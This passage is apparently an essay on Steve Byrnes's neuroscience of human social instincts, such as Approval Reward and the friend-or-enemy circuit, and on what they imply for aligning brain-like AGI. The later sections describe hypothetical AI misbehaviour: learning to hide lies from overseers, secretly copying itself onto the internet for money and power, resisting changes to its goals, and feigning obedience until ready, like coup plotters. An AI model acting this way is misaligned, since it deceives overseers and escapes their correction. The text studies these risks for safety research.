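One of these is the wish for credit. If Beth does Zoe a favor, Zoe is pleased while thinking about Beth, which is when Approval Reward fires. Blame works the same way in reverse. Prestige-seeking follows because people who admire Beth are pleased just to see her. Byrnes thinks that when Beth brings Zoe good news, Zoe's pleasure is rewarding to Beth by itself, and any extra esteem is incidental. A rival view is that prestige is the real goal and Beth brings the news to rise in Zoe's esteem. Byrnes admits that the two views predict more or less the same behavior.

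Approval Reward also leads people to follow norms, but only those of people whose opinion matters to them. For example, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The predictors let people get a faint version of the reward even when they are alone, by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes guesses that some people do this as often as 10,000 times a day, and he calls the resulting feeling pride. When someone important compliments one of his posts, he gets an urge to reread it, and he thinks he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

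In the status posts, Byrnes listed admiration, credit and blame, compassion, and spite as different reasons to lead or follow. A single circuit could account for all of them.

### The drive to feel feared

Approval Reward doesn't explain why anyone would enjoy dominance for its own sake. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes a parallel circuit to explain this. It uses the same brief reading of another person's feelings, but responds to fear or submission instead of pleasure, and the result again depends on arousal. It would fire most strongly when the frightened person is looking at the person they fear. The circuit has an evolutionary benefit because an animal whose rivals submit gets food and mates without a fight. Byrnes also considers calling it a "drive to receive submission", after the way rats roll onto their backs.

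He points out a flaw in his own theory. If a bully threatens two friends and one submits, the other's circuit might fire as though the submission were meant for them. He suggests that the circuit switches off in anyone who is also afraid.

He has done much less work on this drive. In a discussion under *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), someone asked why sociopaths often seek dominance or prestige if they get so little Approval Reward. Byrnes answered that a central type of sociopath has little interest in prestige, but that the drive to feel feared may be strong in some sociopathic people. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of sociopathy. He suspects that sociopaths have low arousal, which weakens the compassion / spite circuit. Low arousal should also weaken the fear circuit, because arousal feeds into both. He may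 have other people in mind, though he doesn't say so, since he thinks some people with the same diagnosis mainly have a problem with anger.

### The explanation of admiration that Byrnes withdrew

According to the status posts, admirers come to want what their idol wants. Beth, a teenage fan, wants to go to a certain bar as soon as she hears that the pop star Alice does. Byrnes called this a "magic trick", and by June 2024 he had two explanations for it. In one, Beth's good feeling about Alice spreads to whatever Alice likes. In the other, Beth expects Alice to like her more if she shares Alice's enthusiasm, and finds that prospect rewarding.

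In May 2025 he rejected the first explanation. If Alice skateboards, Beth may briefly feel good about skateboarding in general. But only thoughts of Alice on a skateboard keep bringing reward, so Beth's brain learns to distinguish them from thoughts of herself on one. Byrnes had already made the general argument in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), a response to Beren Millidge's view that empathy arises naturally because one's own happiness and another person's are similar ideas. Byrnes replied that tofu and feta are similar too, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone go on liking feta after one bite of it.

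In a June 2026 note, Byrnes disowned most of the 2024 post and raised another problem. The spreading was supposed to act on the brain's learned guess about how good a thing is. He now thinks that when one person thinks about another, some innate reward is almost always present and overrides that guess.

The second explanation remains, now as part of Approval Reward. It fits Beth less well than it might seem, because Byrnes stipulated that she is sincere and isn't trying to impress Alice. He can still say that imagined approval trains her to want the bar sincerely. But then her wish should weaken if she comes to believe that Alice would despise her for tagging along, which the spreading of good feeling would not predict.

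The change also affects Byrnes's account of favors, in which Beth repays Alice because admiration makes her want what Alice wants. When a reader asked about gratitude, he gave two other reasons Beth might repay a favor. The favor makes Alice seem more like a friend, so Beth wants her to be happy. Beth also dislikes the thought that Alice might regret helping her. Byrnes himself lost a lot of sleep after someone important to him went out of his way to help and the effort turned out to be a giant waste of that person's time.

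### Objections

The reader who asked about gratitude also asked about envy, such as resenting a friend who wins an award even though the friend is plainly not an enemy. Byrnes no longer considers envy a social instinct. If Sally has a juice box and he has none, he says, seeing her drink reminds him of juice he can't have, just as his lunch bag would during a juice shortage. The social part comes later, when Sally starts to seem like an enemy because she is causing the frustration.

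Guilt over something nobody will ever discover is harder for Byrnes to explain. He replies that a person can be certain nobody will find out and still react as if someone might, just as they might feel anxious sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. This is plausible for small pangs, but Sympathy Reward might explain serious guilt better, since harming a friend should feel bad whether or not the friend knows who did it. The psychologist Sznycer (2019) argues that guilt and shame are separate adaptations with different functions. If so, guilt may not depend on an imagined audience.

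Another reader asked how people came to punish those who break norms. Beth can win approval by scolding a liar only if her friends already take scolding as a sign that she values honesty. In a group where nobody had ever scolded anyone, Approval Reward would give her no reason to start. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, such as when one sister pushes for sushi and the other wants pizza. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, so people can show anger at a liar to impress friends who value honesty. The reader found this plausible if Byrnes could explain how the brain comes to classify someone as an enemy.

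In June 2026, Byrnes wrote that it was still a mystery to him how the friend-or-enemy setting changes. This is a serious gap because his replies about envy, gratitude and punishment all use this setting.

Philosophers and psychologists have other accounts of norms. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, an article on the website Emotion Researcher, describes dedicated mechanisms for learning norms, obeying them and punishing offenders. On that view, the urge to punish need not come from anger. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, which is closer to Byrnes's view, argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is how norms begin to spread. This supports the importance of approval, but it would be equally true if people had learned to value approval.

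### Evidence and the missing neurons

The reader who raised envy found each of Byrnes's answers convincing but complained that he seemed to be "adding more gears" as he went. Byrnes said he was "acutely aware of the risk of post-hoc storytelling" and that much of what he had just written was early brainstorming.

The same reader proposed experiments, including one that would record people's brow and cheek muscles while they saw quickly alternating reminders of a rival's good and bad qualities. It would test Byrnes's claim that nobody sees a person as friend and enemy at the same instant. Byrnes doubted that such studies were worth the time, because experimenters don't know what a subject is thinking about and nobody knows how facial expressions correspond to the signals he proposes. For example, if speakers with stage fright look at the audience's eyes more, he could say that eye contact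 causes the fear, and if they look less, he could say that they are avoiding it.

Byrnes is right that such a result wouldn't settle much, but a theory that fits both outcomes gets no support from either. Most of the everyday examples in its favor have the same weakness. Byrnes did say he would be mildly surprised if arousal didn't jump when a nervous speaker met someone's eye, but that even this probably wouldn't change his mind on anything important.

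Most of the biological evidence Byrnes cites comes from rodents. In chapter 13 of his 2022 series, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says rodent studies have clearly established that groups of neurons, especially in the hypothalamus, can control innate social reactions. His 2024 essay adds two studies of helping. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats will choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that benefits another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats free other rats from restraints only if they feel friendly toward them. The second result fits a circuit with a setting for friends and enemies. Byrnes concedes that both results could occur without his circuit, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

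Nobody has located the central parts of the circuit. Byrnes guesses that the signal for another person comes from a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and that the friend-or-enemy setting is somewhere in the medial hypothalamus. He expects the setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. The signal for another person's pleasure may not have its own cells. He is more confident about arousal, which he attributes to the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons. He accepts, though, that treating arousal as a single quantity is too simple. A third version of the essay, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, came out as a preprint on 27 May 2026.

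Byrnes would trust anatomy more than psychology. Researchers could find the brainstem cells that respond to faces, trace their connections, and study whether each target carries the signal that another person is present. They could do this in rodents, but rodents may not care about being liked, and almost no comparable data exists on the human hypothalamus.

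## What Byrnes concludes for the design of AGI

The two status posts contain no proposal for AGI. Byrnes gave a brief opinion in June 2024, in the post on liking and admiring that replaced his first theory of status. He found the idea of an AGI with the full human range of status-seeking terrifying, but thought a drive to feel liked might help an AGI follow human norms. He had no strong opinion on whether to build in such a drive, and was still undecided in March 2026.

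### The trouble with ordinary rewards

Byrnes is writing about brain-like AGI. He expects someone will eventually work out the brain's main learning algorithm, or reinvent something similar. The result would be a reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns to do whatever leads to reward. Its programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that determines when the agent gets reward. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes predicts they won't know what to write in it.

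He explains in *Reward Function Design* (8 December 2025) why the obvious reward functions are dangerous. Almost all the ones researchers use are "behaviorist", his term for reward functions that depend only on what the AI visibly does or on the state of the world. If programmers penalize an AI for lying, the penalty comes only when they notice the lie, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. Small deceptions work, and a capable AI could move on to much worse ones, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

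Human social drives also respond to thoughts. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers to give his spouse a small bubble tea if he vaporizes a planet of happy aliens, without anyone ever knowing. He would refuse because just thinking about the aliens' suffering triggers a penalty in his brain.

Byrnes thinks language models follow norms for a different reason. They learn largely by imitating people, most of whom have Approval Reward, so they pick up some of the same behavior. He believes this makes them potentially safe but keeps them from becoming AGI, since imitation can't take them far beyond what people have already written. That limit looks doubtful. A reader of his March 2026 post *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Even if Byrnes is wrong about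 the limit, his worry about rewards may still matter for language models. He thinks it applies equally to any language model whose abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

### An AGI that has only friends

In November 2025 Byrnes suggested that an easy change to the compassion / spite circuit for an AGI would be to fix its friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". The AGI would still get Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but it would never enjoy anyone's suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes isn't worried that it would be too soft on bullies, because sympathy for the victims, together with ordinary planning, would give it enough reason to stop the bullies.

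Byrnes is more worried that the AGI would misread people, because the circuit relies on briefly simulating what they feel. An AGI that had never felt spite might not recognize it in others, and the same goes for any other major emotion that its designers left out. He therefore reluctantly thinks that an AGI may need a very low level of spite, or may need spite temporarily during training. He hopes there is a workaround. Without one, the design loses much of its appeal, because the designers would have to make sure that the spite stayed low.

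### How Approval Reward could fail

Fixing the setting would address only one of the ways disapproval fails to restrain people. Byrnes is especially interested in how Approval Reward holds up under extreme differences in power, which a powerful AGI would create.

Guilt over things nobody will discover restrains people, at least in the short term, but Byrnes thinks this depends on the situation resembling earlier ones in which they were caught. An AGI that was very good at hiding things would have few memories of being caught.

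People can also avoid hearing disapproval. Someone may stop mentioning an interest that their friends look down on, and may eventually find new friends who think it's cool. Other people don't notice the disapproval. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old boy who begs him to watch a video game, hears Byrnes say he still doesn't care, and thanks him, beaming. The boy assumes that others feel as he does. An AGI with a very different mind from ours could easily make the same mistake.

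Treating critics as enemies is worse, because their distress then becomes welcome. Byrnes's example is people who tortured heretics while knowing that the heretics had feelings. The friend-only design should prevent this, but it doesn't stop an AGI from treating critics as unimportant. One reader observed that nobody cares whether birds approve of their lunch, and wondered if an AGI would see people the same way. Under Byrnes's theory this is a serious danger, because the reward shrinks when the stakes feel low. If no human could help or harm an AGI, human approval might bring it very little reward, even if it regarded everyone as a friend.

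Powerful people also tend to surround themselves with flatterers, because they can choose their company and praise feels good. The people around them want approval too, and want it most from someone important. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he talked to famous people he admired, he felt an unusually strong urge to please them. An AGI that wanted approval could find plenty of people willing to give it, or create other AIs that would.

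A group can come to value almost anything because its members want each other's approval. Byrnes gives the examples of baggy jeans and skateboarding, and calls the results semi-arbitrary "status games". A reader worried that many copies of an AI might seek approval from one another instead of from people, and that their values would drift.

A person may be able to choose whose approval counts. One reader reported having been "pathologically selfless" before replacing the imagined judge in their head with a fictional character they had invented. They then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one person's self-report, but an AGI that could edit itself would have far more scope to do the same. Byrnes told another reader that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AGI, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

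### Deference and changing goals

Byrnes is among those who expect powerful AIs to pursue their goals ruthlessly. Many people find this prediction bizarre, because neither humans nor language models usually act that way. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (3 December 2025), Byrnes argues that the two sides disagree because most people take Approval Reward for granted, while theories of rational agents leave it out.

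His argument depends on where people's desires about their own desires come from. Suppose an AI wants to cure cancer. If it stopped wanting this, a cure would become less likely, so it has a reason to keep wanting it. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so theorists expect AIs to resist changes to their goals.

Byrnes thinks that people's wishes of this kind come mostly from Approval Reward. We want to have the desires that our friends and idols would admire, which is why someone can crave candy and wish they didn't. If the people we look up to admire personal growth, we welcome changes in our own goals. Byrnes concedes that this explanation is incomplete, since someone who hopes to impress a friend next week has an ordinary goal and a reason to protect it.

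He explains deference in a similar way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that if we were trying to help some creatures and they really disliked our method, normal people would say we should try another. Byrnes agrees and attributes this response to Approval Reward. An AI that cared only about the outcome would not have this reason to stop. It might give way if the creatures could block its plan, but otherwise it would carry on.

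Byrnes applies the same reasoning to institutions. He estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms as an end in itself, so honest police officers and judges can keep the remaining 1% more or less under control. He expects that no AGI would have this motivation by default. Programmers would have to deliberately build in Approval Reward, and nobody yet knows how.

### What readers objected to

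One reader was angered by the assumption that intelligence is ruthless unless something restrains it. The reader objected that humans are the only example we have of human-level general intelligence, and they are deeply social, so it is odd to treat them as the anomaly. Byrnes replied that about 1% of people are fairly sociopathic, and that everyone else can understand an enemy without caring about them. For example, people lock prison doors because they know that prisoners want to leave.

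This is a good answer to the claim that understanding people and caring about them always go together, but it doesn't show that ruthlessness is the default. Byrnes bases that claim on the workings of reinforcement learning and planning algorithms, which search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. He expanded this reply into a separate post in February 2026.

Another reader suggested that a rational agent might develop something like Approval Reward on its own, because doing what one's community approves of is a sensible rule in an unpredictable world. Even tipping a waiter one does not expect to see again could be worthwhile, in case that waiter later saves one's life. Byrnes replied that he follows a rule of wearing boots in the snow, but now that he understands the reason for it, he sometimes leaves them at home, and he usually judges this well. An AGI that sought approval only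 for its advantages would likewise stop when there were none, which is when people would most need it to continue.

A third reader expected companies to avoid AIs that are hard to steer, because customers want reliable products. Byrnes replied that people who plan a coup behave obediently until they are ready, so a dangerous AI could also be a reliable product. He added that researchers like to build impressive things even when doing so isn't profitable, and gave the game-playing program MuZero as an example.

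The complaint that Approval Reward explains too much is harder to dismiss. Byrnes had written that someone who saves for a car is usually motivated by pride in the plan, and a reader asked what this theory predicts that others don't. Someone else said their aging parents had started exercising partly to please them, but mainly because the parents thought it was worthwhile. Byrnes agreed that other drives can support long plans. For example, a hungry person might spend an hour getting food even if they were embarrassed about it. That makes it hard to say how much of human planning depends on approval. The argument about deference still holds, since it requires only that approval shapes which of their own desires people endorse.

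### Did evolution align people to status?

Any plan to copy a social drive assumes that a designer can aim an agent at something as abstract as approval. Writers on AI often cite evolution as a warning that this may be hard, since natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, yet people use contraception to avoid having children. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, a LessWrong contributor named Eli argued that evolution did much better at making people pursue status. To win prestige by local standards, people spend decades on careers that didn't exist when humans evolved.

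The debate resumed in January 2026, after Eli had conceded that the post was badly written and narrowed its claim. Eli now rejected only the idea that evolution can't give people abstract goals and must rely on simple ones close to the senses, such as a taste for sugar. Men usually still find a woman attractive after learning that she is infertile, which suggests that their desire depends on appearance. But people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces, so no fixed list of sights and sounds could explain the desire for prestige.

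Byrnes replied that the senses are still involved, though indirectly, since the brain extends Approval Reward from face-to-face meetings to online ones. This works because "I am happy" and "you are happy" involve the same idea of happiness. Evolution couldn't use this method for an arbitrary goal such as having many descendants. Byrnes had also questioned whether people pursue status as a single goal. Bob may want to sit with the cool kids at lunch and, at dinner, dream of being a movie star, without ever connecting the two.

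Another reader suspected that "status" is just our name for whatever humans ended up seeking, in which case evolution would seem to have succeeded in making us seek status no matter what we sought. This reader had learned that grooming is a mark of status in some primates, but that hadn't made them want to be groomed. Byrnes had a similar doubt, and noted that people addicted to flattering digital friends could get approval without gaining status.

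Designers can take some encouragement from the debate, because a social drive evidently can keep working in completely new settings. But evolution favored any desires that led people to leave descendants, whereas the designers of an AGI would need it to want something quite specific.

### Still undecided

Byrnes has two rough plans for aligning brain-like AGI. One is to plant good desires in the AGI directly and hope they last as it learns. The other is to give it a reward function based on human social instincts. The argument for the second is that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, so such a reward can sometimes produce good results. In *My AGI safety research* he wrote that both plans had severe problems and that he had nothing better. His biggest worry about the second was that our instincts may work well only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and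 faces some balance of power, for as long as it exists. He doubted that these conditions would be feasible for an AGI. He also wrote that he did not yet know what would happen if someone built an AGI with human-like social instincts.

In his March 2026 post, Byrnes discusses pride, the part of Approval Reward that seems most promising. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could perhaps win it by pretending to be honest. But Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by this plan, so it feels bad as soon as he thinks of it. Byrnes sees this as a human version of Christiano's idea of an AI that judges each plan by whether its supervisor would approve of it now. Such an AI wouldn't brainwash its supervisor into approving later, because the supervisor would object to that plan now.

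No supervisor could check millions of plans, so the AI would have to consult a learned imitation of the supervisor. The imitation might be wrong, or might have to judge plans that the real supervisor couldn't understand. A reader asked what would correct the AI if the approval it imagined diverged from what is good. Byrnes didn't have an answer. He said he studies human motives as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, to learn how they work, and that the eventual design might look nothing like a human. He told the reader that he had no plan for aligning AGI and was still trying to find one or to prove that none exists.
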